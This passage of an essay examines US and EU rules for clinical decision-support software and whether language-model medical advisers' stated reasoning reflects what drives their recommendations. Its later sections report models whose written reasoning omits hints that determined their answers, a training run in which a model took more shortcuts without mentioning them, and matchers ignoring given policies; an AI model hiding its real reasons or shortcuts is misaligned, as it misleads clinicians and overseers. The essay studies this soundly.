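FDA's 2022 guidance excluded urgent decisions under the third criterion. The 2026 version excludes them under the fourth, which makes more sense because the problem is a lack of time for review. Covington notes that the practical result is the same. The text FDA first published on 6 January 2026 still mentioned urgency under the third criterion, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. FDA deleted the reference on 29 January.

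A more important change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. FDA still maintains that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third criterion, but it now says that it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program otherwise meets the criteria. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, describes this as more explicitly permitting single recommendations. However, this is only a policy of not enforcing the rules, and FDA could change it without a new law. The cardiovascular program falls under this policy.

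The new policy removes an incentive to pad lists of recommendations. Under the old one, a program that found one suitable drug might have been better off legally listing two poor ones as well. Spitzer's experiment with radiologists suggests that long lists aren't necessarily safer.

But someone has to decide that only one option is appropriate, and if FDA does not review the product before it goes on sale, that will be the developer. One of FDA's examples of acceptable software recommends a specific antibiotic on the basis of symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. MYCIN did something similar, and the specialists who judged its prescriptions often disagreed about the right one. (MYCIN itself would probably be a device, since meningitis is an emergency.)

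The metformin program might not qualify for the new policy if it displayed only "start metformin", because other drugs, such as linagliptin, could also be suitable. It would be more likely to qualify for exemption if it listed several drugs with the reasons for each, much as PROforma did.

Lawyers who advise developers differ on how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that will allow more products onto the market without FDA review, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Which description fits depends on the product, because the updates substantially help developers whose programs give one answer to a non-urgent question but don't help developers of sepsis alarms.

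Covington also complains that the guidance does not address tools for patients or AI. FDA does mention AI techniques, but only as one of the methods a developer might need to describe. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 asking for views on how to regulate generative AI.

### Does a description of the model help with one recommendation?

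Three of the four kinds of information that FDA recommends describe the program in general. They can help a doctor decide whether to use it for her patient. If the developers tested it only on people under 70, she has reason to be wary of its advice about a man of 71. But she can't use a general description to find a mistake in his record.

Even a good description of how a model was developed can fail to reveal a mistake that affects many patients. The developers of the 1990s pneumonia models could truthfully have written that they had trained and tested them on thousands of hospital patients. An unusually alert reader might have asked how the hospitals had treated those patients, but the numbers would have reassured most readers, who might then have sent home someone with asthma. If the screen had displayed "asthma: lowers risk", those readers would have had a specific claim to question.

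FDA seems to recognise this, because two of its examples fail the fourth criterion for want of detail about individual recommendations. One program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers used 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the labelling identifies its purpose, users and patients. FDA would still regulate it as a device for three reasons:

- The doctor cannot tell which information from the patient's record or the radiologist's report the program considers.
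- The developers do not give enough detail to show that they tested the program on independent data, or whether the results would apply to other patients.
- The doctor cannot see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

The other program ranks treatments for depression according to the outcomes of clinical studies. It does not qualify for the exemption because the doctor cannot get the full study reports, see which studies best match her patient or read the warnings on the drugs' labels. A cancer program in another FDA example can be exempt because it supplies the study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. A doctor would need a lot of time to make full use of this material.

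These standards are demanding, but FDA does not discuss whether the on-screen explanation is faithful to the model. Its recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software", so software can qualify for exemption even if people cannot read its model. A developer could combine a neural network with a post-hoc method such as SHAP and argue that its list shows the key variables. If the list misdescribed the network, as Rudin warns can happen, the doctor might approve a bad recommendation because the reasons looked good.

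### Can a regulated device explain less?

A developer whose program is too opaque to meet the fourth criterion can either disclose more or accept regulation as a device. The criterion does not require a developer who accepts regulation to disclose anything, and FDA's guidance on exemption does not cover the rules for devices. A doctor might therefore learn less about why a regulated sepsis alarm went off than about why an exempt program recommended a type of allergy tablet.

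London's view of medical evidence can be used to defend this arrangement. If a regulator has examined good evidence that a product works, the doctor has less need to examine its reasoning, and in an emergency she has no time to do so anyway. But for many devices, the developer has to show only that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which is much weaker evidence than the careful studies London had in mind.

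Device makers must give doctors some information, since their labelling must include adequate directions for use. FDA also says it based its recommendations for the fourth criterion partly on its experience evaluating devices, which suggests that some device makers already provide similar information.

There is a good case for requiring regulated devices to show the facts about the individual patient as well. The FDA can examine how a product performs across thousands of patients, but it cannot know that a patient's kidney test is out of date. A doctor can check the test's date in a second, even in an emergency. Requiring the doctor to read about the program's development data is harder to justify if the regulator has already examined them.

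Exempt software has the opposite weakness, because no regulator has to examine its evidence before doctors use it. The main safeguard is a doctor who reads the basis of the advice and rejects wrong advice, but the experiments on automation bias give little reason to depend on that.

### The American rule on "source attributes"

Another American rule required developers to disclose information about predictive tools, whether or not they were medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

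From January 2025, the rule, called HTI-1, required any certified product that offered a predictive tool to come with 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists among them who built and paid for the tool, its purpose, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to reach a plain-language description directly on the screen or through a link. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks.

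The attributes covered much of what FDA recommends for exempt software, as well as funding and plans for monitoring. Because they described the tool and not the patient, they would not have helped the doctor in the metformin case, but would have been more useful to a hospital deciding whether to switch on a sepsis model.

ONC has now abolished what it called the "model card" requirements. Its proposed rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed all of these requirements and 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final version, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria. The rule still removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage risks, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). It takes effect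 on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

ONC originally argued that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness and that the White House wanted less regulation of AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic reports that when ONC issued the final rule, it said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health records software, welcomed several of the changes in HTI-5 but did not mention the cards.

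A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the main readers had always been the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety, not clinicians. This seems right. A committee choosing between two sepsis models can spend weeks studying a description of development data, while a nurse on a night shift has no use for it. Evidence that clinicians ignore the cards is a reason to keep them off the bedside screen, but it does little to justify letting developers withhold them from the committee.

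Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the case when it concludes that this record will exist only where a hospital demands it in a contract. A developer who claims exemption under the Cures Act still has to let professionals review the basis of its advice, and FDA recommends describing data and validation for that purpose. But these recommendations are not binding and do not cover plans for monitoring. Large hospitals can probably negotiate for the information, while a small practice may have to accept whatever the developer provides. In England, by contrast, under NHS standards both the manufacturer and the organisation that uses the software are expected to document its hazards.

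Nonalgorithmic argues that hospitals should also keep their own records, and cites a pilot in which Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, used AI to screen requests for treatment. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the other 38% and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. This software is used to help decide what an insurer will pay for, so it is not clinical decision support, but a hospital could learn as much about its own software by recording each recommendation and what the doctor then did.

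### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union requires more transparency from the AI systems it regulates more strictly. The AI Act of 2024 classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. European device law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and a developer can't avoid it by making the advice reviewable. Three articles of the Act deal with understanding a system's output.

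| Article | Who it is for | What it requires | When it applies to medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital | A system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output, and instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and input data | 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it | 2 August 2028 |
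| 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | It does not cover a system merely because it is a medical device |

Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it is less useful to patients than it first appears. Medical devices fall under Annex I, although Annex III does include systems for emergency patient triage. A woman who waited for hours in a hospital because software had rated her case as minor might therefore be entitled to an explanation. The man who received metformin would have no such right under Article 86.

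Articles 13 and 14 could lead to very different products, depending on how regulators interpret them. A manufacturer might argue that a good manual and accuracy figures for each group of patients make a system transparent enough. Article 13 requires information about the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system without that ability is not automatically unlawful. But it is hard to see how a doctor could properly interpret "metformin, suitability 94%", or know when to override it, without seeing which facts about the patient it was based on. Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not protect them from it, but a manufacturer would at least have to consider it during design.

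These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, an industry federation in Luxembourg. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law delayed the duties for medical devices by a year. For the uses in Annex III, the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

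The rules for medical devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal by the European Commission to make device law the main framework for medical AI. If the EU adopts it, what a doctor can see of a program's reasoning may depend more on the revised device law than on Articles 13 and 14.

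## Language-model advisers: is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

Language models now diagnose difficult written cases more accurately than many doctors, and they can give fluent reasons for whatever they conclude. In October 2026, *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with access to reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* earlier that year, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on several diagnostic tasks, some using real emergency cases.

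When Fox asked for reviewable decisions in 1990, he could assume that a skilled supervisor knew more than the program. For some diagnoses that is no longer true. The supervisor also has much more to read, and it is less clear how a language model's stated reasoning relates to its decision.

### How MAI-DxO works through a case

The test behind the 83% imitates a consultation. Nori, Daswani and colleagues built it from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and describe it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only on request. If the published case lacks the result of a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up one that fits, because "not available"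 would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. *SDBench*, also by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the public version, which adds cases from hospital records.

MAI-DxO makes a single language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and revises them after each finding.
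- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the study. A patient with bleeding gums and missing teeth bruised easily and had suffered months of falls and weak legs. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disease and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which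 confirmed scurvy.

The 2025 version of the study, which used OpenAI's o3 model, shows how much the panel itself contributed.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, saving money | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3, and the panel helped most clearly by choosing tests more economically. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, makes a similar point about the 2026 results, which were best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. He adds that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and neither took part. The physicians' score also depended on their working conditions. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that they scored only 22% without reference materials.

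A doctor who reads the panel's transcript can see which diagnoses it considered, how each result changed their order, and what the Challenger objected to. The transcript offers much more than a sepsis score does, and it resembles PROforma's arguments for and against each option. But Nori and colleagues scored the diagnoses and the cost of reaching them, and neither score shows whether the debate determined the outcome. A model can also reach the right diagnosis with a poor list of alternatives. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study by Arya Rao and colleagues in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the conditions a doctor should consider.

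### Why a written reason may not be the real one

MYCIN explained its reasoning by printing the rules it had just run. A language model computes each word from billions of learned numbers, so it has no such rules to print. It produces an explanation the same way it produces a recommendation. If a doctor asks for reasons afterwards, she gets the kind of text that usually accompanies such a recommendation, and that text may or may not match what led to the recommendation.

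Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps because each word depends on the words before it, so the written steps can influence the answer. But the written reasoning may not include everything that influences the answer, and some of the steps may have no effect on it.

Suppose a language model recommends metformin for the 71-year-old man and writes, "His filtration rate of 62 is safely above 30." The sentence accurately reports the record. But the model may have recommended metformin because most texts about newly treated type 2 diabetes do, and it might have done so even if his rate were 26. The doctor can't tell from the sentence, but could test this by changing the 62 to 26 and running the model again.

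Sometimes it hardly matters whether an explanation gives the software's real reasons. A low vitamin C level supports a diagnosis of scurvy whatever led MAI-DxO to order the test, and the doctor can rely on the laboratory result. The real reasons matter when she can't confirm the conclusion independently, or when she assumes that a factor played no part because the explanation doesn't mention it. They also matter to a hospital that uses explanations of past cases to predict what the software will do in the next case.

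### Testing an explanation by changing the record

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. They remove the stated reason and see whether the decision changes, as in the metformin example, or they add something that should be irrelevant, such as a note that a senior colleague prefers linagliptin. If the recommendation then switches to linagliptin, a faithful explanation would mention the note.

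The clearest clinical results come from software that matches patients to research trials. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), researchers at Stanford, UCLA, Emory and the Mayo Clinic prompted language-model matchers to explain why they had rejected a patient. Another model rewrote the patient's record so that those reasons no longer applied, and a third checked that the new record was realistic and contained no new reason for rejection. The matcher then assessed the patient again using the new record.

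The most faithful matcher changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and the least faithful in 26.6%. A patient told that she was ineligible because of a low blood count could have it treated, return, and still be rejected. Asking one matcher to list everything that would have to change raised its rate from 48.9% to only 57.7%. Using a stronger model didn't help. With the same step-by-step reasoning method, GPT-5 scored 59.5% and the older GPT-4.1 scored 65.0%.

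These figures probably exaggerate the problem. A clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records judged about 80% of the changes valid. If the patient was still ineligible after every invalid rewrite, the best matcher would score 81% (65 out of 80) on the valid ones, and the worst would score 33%. A matcher's decision might also have rested on a second good reason missing from its explanation. The explanation would then be incomplete rather than false, though the patient would be no better off.

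Outside medicine, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used the second test in an experiment cited by Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*. They slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result shows that reasoning written before an answer can leave out what determined that answer.

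Training can make a model's stated reasoning a less reliable guide to its real reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

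A medical software company could easily repeat the mistake on purpose. If its reviewers mark down explanations that include openly stated guesses, training may teach the model to leave those statements out while it continues to guess. A doctor would then no longer read "I am assuming the kidney test is still current", even though the recommendation depended on that assumption.

### ArgEval: arguments drawn from guidelines

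One way around the problem is to let the language model read documents but not make the decision. Dejl and colleagues do this in ArgEval, which combines language models with the kind of argumentation that Fox's group developed.

Before ArgEval is given any patient's case, it uses a language model to read clinical guidelines, list the possible treatments, and write arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a strength from 0 to 1 and a condition for when it applies, such as "over 70". For each patient, the language model only extracts facts from the case description. Ordinary software then removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet and calculates a score for each treatment.

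If the arguments for a treatment have strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, their combined strength is

S = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

The software combines the arguments against it the same way to get A. In the best-performing versions, every treatment starts at 0.5 and its final score is

0.5 + 0.5 × (S − A)

In an invented example, two arguments for a long course of radiotherapy have strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, and one argument against it, that the patient is elderly, has a strength of 0.7. The combined strength of the supporting arguments, S, is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which slightly favours the treatment. A doctor who thinks age should count for more can raise 0.7 to 0.9, and the score drops to 0.45. The software computes the score only from these arguments, so the explanation is faithful to that step.

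It does not explain why the language model gave an argument 0.7. The formula for S is the one MYCIN used to combine certainty factors, so it has the same weakness when reasons overlap. In one of Dejl and colleagues' cases, four arguments for the longer course outweighed two against it, although the four seem to have made much the same point, that the patient was in good general condition.

The researchers tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They gave it four guidelines and kept nine treatments, leaving out combinations of treatments even though many patients receive them. An oncologist helped them choose the patient characteristics and the rules for determining the right answers. They used every combination of age, general condition, tumour location, sex and one genetic marker to produce 360 short case descriptions, which gave 3,240 judgements about whether a treatment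 was suitable.

The best of the sixteen versions matched 88.2% of these judgements, compared with 86.3% for the same language model when the researchers asked it directly to score each treatment. The worst version matched 44.3%. A mistake in the general arguments affects every patient they apply to, so a hospital would have to test the version it planned to use. The scoring was lenient, because a score close to 0.5 could count as right under two of the three labels ("recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended").

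A correction to ArgEval carries over to later patients, whereas an ordinary language model may repeat a mistake with the next patient even after a doctor corrects it. Dejl and colleagues took a version that matched 80.1% of the judgements and examined a single case. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about the longer radiotherapy course. They also clarified two definitions, because the program included the conditions that make surgery unsafe but had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The match rate rose to 87.8%, so reviewing one case corrected about 250 judgements.

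That figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit. A third of the 360 descriptions involve a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction about the thalamus was certain to have a large effect, and the researchers measured it on the same set of cases. In a hospital, a mistaken correction would spread just as widely. ArgEval would need controls on who may change an argument and a log of every change. Investigators had no such log when the lead-screening alert in Boston failed.

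### VERDICT: what would change the decision?

The researchers who tested the trial matchers also built their own, called VERDICT. A language model translates a trial's entry requirements into logical conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then decides whether the patient is eligible. The table shows how this might work for the man with diabetes and an invented trial of a new drug.

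| Requirement | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Yes | Observed | Diagnosis in the record |
| Age 18 to 75 | 71 | Observed | Date of birth |
| Filtration rate of at least 45 | 62 | Observed | Blood test, fourteen months ago |
| No heart failure | None | Filled in by policy | The hospital treats an unrecorded diagnosis as absent |
| Can attend monthly visits | Unknown | Unresolved | The decision assumes that he can |

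The status column shows which facts someone recorded and which the program assumed, and the doctor can override any row and rerun the solver. VERDICT also calculates the smallest change that would reverse the decision. If this man's filtration rate were 40, it would report that he needs a rate of at least 45 to qualify.

That calculation is less useful for someone who already qualifies. Failing any one requirement would exclude him, and the method treats all such changes as equally small. It could therefore report that he would become ineligible at 76 and leave out the kidney test, the entry most likely to be wrong.

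On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT was right 90.2% of the time, and the best matcher that worked only in text was right 87.9% of the time with the same language model. A panel of language models had supplied most of the answers for that test. On 363 pairs with official human judgements, VERDICT was right 83.8% of the time. The researchers traced all 59 of its disagreements with those judgements:

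- In 31, VERDICT filled in missing information differently from the people who had judged the cases.
- In 14, the official judgement was about whether a trial was relevant, which is a looser standard than eligibility.
- In 10, the language model had misread the text.
- In 4, a requirement could not be settled from the record or the trial description was incomplete.

An ordinary matcher's mistakes would be much harder to sort this way. A reviewer should check for missing information first, since it caused three times as many of the listed disagreements as misreading did.

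The text-only matchers handled missing information inconsistently. Even when the researchers applied the policy to each missing item for them, the matchers reached the decision the policy required in only 71% to 81% of cases. VERDICT's solver always applies the policy the same way if the language model has translated the text correctly. The guarantee that its stated reasons drive its decisions also depends on correct translation, because the solver can reason correctly from a kidney result that the language model has copied wrongly.

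A clinician compared explanations without knowing which system had produced them. The clinician judged VERDICT's more useful than one competitor's in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and more useful than another's in 11 of 16, with two ties. These results reflect only one person's opinion, and the patient records were synthetic and much tidier than real ones. Nobody tested whether the explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes.

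### Recommendations that need a rule's permission

*Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes a system that uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts, covering dengue fever, malaria and influenza. The system can recommend a confirmatory test only if nobody has yet measured the relevant finding and a list reviewed by clinicians names a test for it. With each recommendation, it records the rule, the facts that triggered the rule and the source. The system currently writes its reports from fixed templates. Das and colleagues intend to let a language model phrase them, using only permitted content, but have not tested this.

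The system distinguishes among findings that were never measured, findings that were recorded incompletely, and normal findings. To test whether this distinction matters, the researchers treated all three as missing in 90 assessments of 30 patients, and the recommendations changed in 20. The system added ten unnecessary virus tests and, more seriously, dropped ten recommendations for urgent review of patients with a warning sign of severe dengue. A readable explanation would not have prevented these errors, because the system would have applied its rules correctly to a wrong description of the evidence.

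Das and colleagues also audited records for 11,289 patients. The description of the evidence was consistent in 99.29% of 1.7 million entries, and all 12,117 inconsistencies came from five recurring patterns. When they planted 450 faults, such as an invented rule or a false fact about the patient, their checking program found every one. These are good results for record-keeping, but the researchers say they do not show that the recommendations are clinically right. If the record wrongly marks a test as done, the rules will stop the system from recommending it, and the checks will not detect the error.

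Designers can also check rules before any patient is involved. Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, label each piece of evidence by type and reject any rule that uses the wrong type, whether a person or an AI wrote the rule. In their demonstration, each genetic variant passes through a fixed sequence of rules. The first rule that applies decides the result, and the audit trail shows which rule it was. A similar check could reject any rule that declares a drug safe without a laboratory result, but it could not require the result to be recent, because their language does not support reasoning about time.

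### What a correct citation proves

Many language-model advisers cite guidelines or papers. Citation is easier to build than a solver, and it gives the doctor a source to open. But a citation can be taken as proof of several things, and a reader who checks one of them learns little about the others.

| What the reader may assume | How to check it | In the metformin case |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Open it | There is such a guideline |
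| It supports the sentence | Read the passage | It does recommend metformin first |
| It applies to this patient | Compare him with the patients it covers | Only if his kidneys work well enough |
| It led to the recommendation | Remove or change the source and run the program again | Unknown |
| Nothing important contradicts it | Search for other evidence | Another hospital measured a rate of 26 |

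Automatic checks often cover only the first few rows of this table. In Das and colleagues' audit, all 1.7 million entries led to a source file, but the program that looked for planted faults tested only whether the file existed, not whether the relevant passage supported the statement. All of the program's citation checks could pass even if the file contained a wrong medical fact.

An explanation can also cite the right entry in a patient's record and still be unfaithful. The clinician who compared VERDICT with other matchers rated one of them, ZSPM, 4.25 out of 5 on average for how well its claims could be traced to the record. But ZSPM changed its decision only 26.6% of the time when its stated reasons no longer applied, although that test used a different prompt.

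Citations are still useful, because a doctor who can open the guideline in one click may notice the warning about kidneys two lines below the sentence the software quoted. But even an argument that follows a guideline faithfully can be wrong for the patient. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two physicians quoted in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), point out that real patients often have combinations of illnesses, social circumstances or goals that the guidelines and trials did not cover. ArgEval can only build arguments from what its guidelines contain, so it has no argument about a patient who would rather have fewer weeks of treatment than a slightly longer life, unless somebody adds one.

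### Can a doctor review a better diagnostician?

If a system is right more often than the doctor, her corrections could do more harm than good. Consider 100 cases like those in the Microsoft study, with the system right in 83 and wrong in 17. Suppose a doctor spots half of the 17 mistakes and finds the right diagnosis in 36% of those, her usual rate with reference materials. She would correct about three diagnoses. If she also rejected more than three of the 83 correct ones, the patients as a group would have been better off without her review. Three is probably an overestimate, because the cases the system gets wrong are probably harder than average.

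The calculation assumes she replaces the system's diagnosis with her own. She could instead order another test, ask a specialist, or check the facts the diagnosis depends on. A needless blood test does far less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so she can reasonably be suspicious much more often.

The Microsoft test is also least informative about how well the system checks facts. The gatekeeper's findings come from the case or are consistent with it, so the system never encounters an outdated kidney test, a result from another patient, or a hospital stay missing from the record. All of these problems occur with real patients, and a generalist who could never have diagnosed scurvy can still ask whether the man has been in hospital lately. According to 박, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study should show how accurate the system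 remains under those conditions.

Doctors have a larger role in treatment decisions than in diagnosis. Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing what to do next means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. They want a clinician to be accountable for that choice, and think this accountability is real "only when the clinician still reasons about the decision". She can reason from the software's stated reasons even if they had no effect on its recommendation, provided they are true and sufficient, but she shouldn't assume they are complete.

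### When the software writes the order

Some newer systems prepare prescriptions, send messages to patients or start a series of tasks. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels for such software. They assign a level to each action in its setting, so one product can have different levels for different tasks. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

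| Level | Example | Who authorises the action? |
|---|---|---|
| A0: information | Shows the man's kidney results | The doctor decides everything |
| A1: advice | Recommends metformin | The doctor writes the prescription |
| A2: confirmed execution | Drafts the prescription | The doctor must approve it before it goes out |
| A3: bounded delegation | Renews the prescription while his kidney results stay within limits | Nobody approves each renewal |
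| A4: adaptive management | Adjusts his drugs and doses over months | Nobody approves each change |

At level A1, a doctor who is too busy to read the advice can ignore it, and nothing happens to the patient. At A2, the easiest thing is to click "approve", so Liu and Liu require approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A button that signs twelve prescriptions at once would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. A better screen would show the few facts the prescription depends on, their dates, and any assumptions the program made. From A3 upwards, the software can act before anyone has seen its reasons. If it relied on an old kidney test, the man would already have taken the tablets by the time anyone saw this in the audit trail.

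Liu and Liu don't think every system should move up the levels, and they want hospitals to suspend an action when the conditions for it no longer hold. Their paper is a proposal, and its examples do not show that delegated actions are safe. Hospitals could reasonably start by delegating actions that are easy to undo. Ordering an unnecessary repeat blood test without approval wastes a little money, but starting metformin without approval could injure someone.

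A hospital should not rely on written instructions to the language model to enforce its limits, because the trial matchers often did not follow a policy they had been given. Ordinary software can compare the date of the kidney test with a fixed limit, order a new test if the old one has expired, and hold the prescription until a doctor has seen the result.
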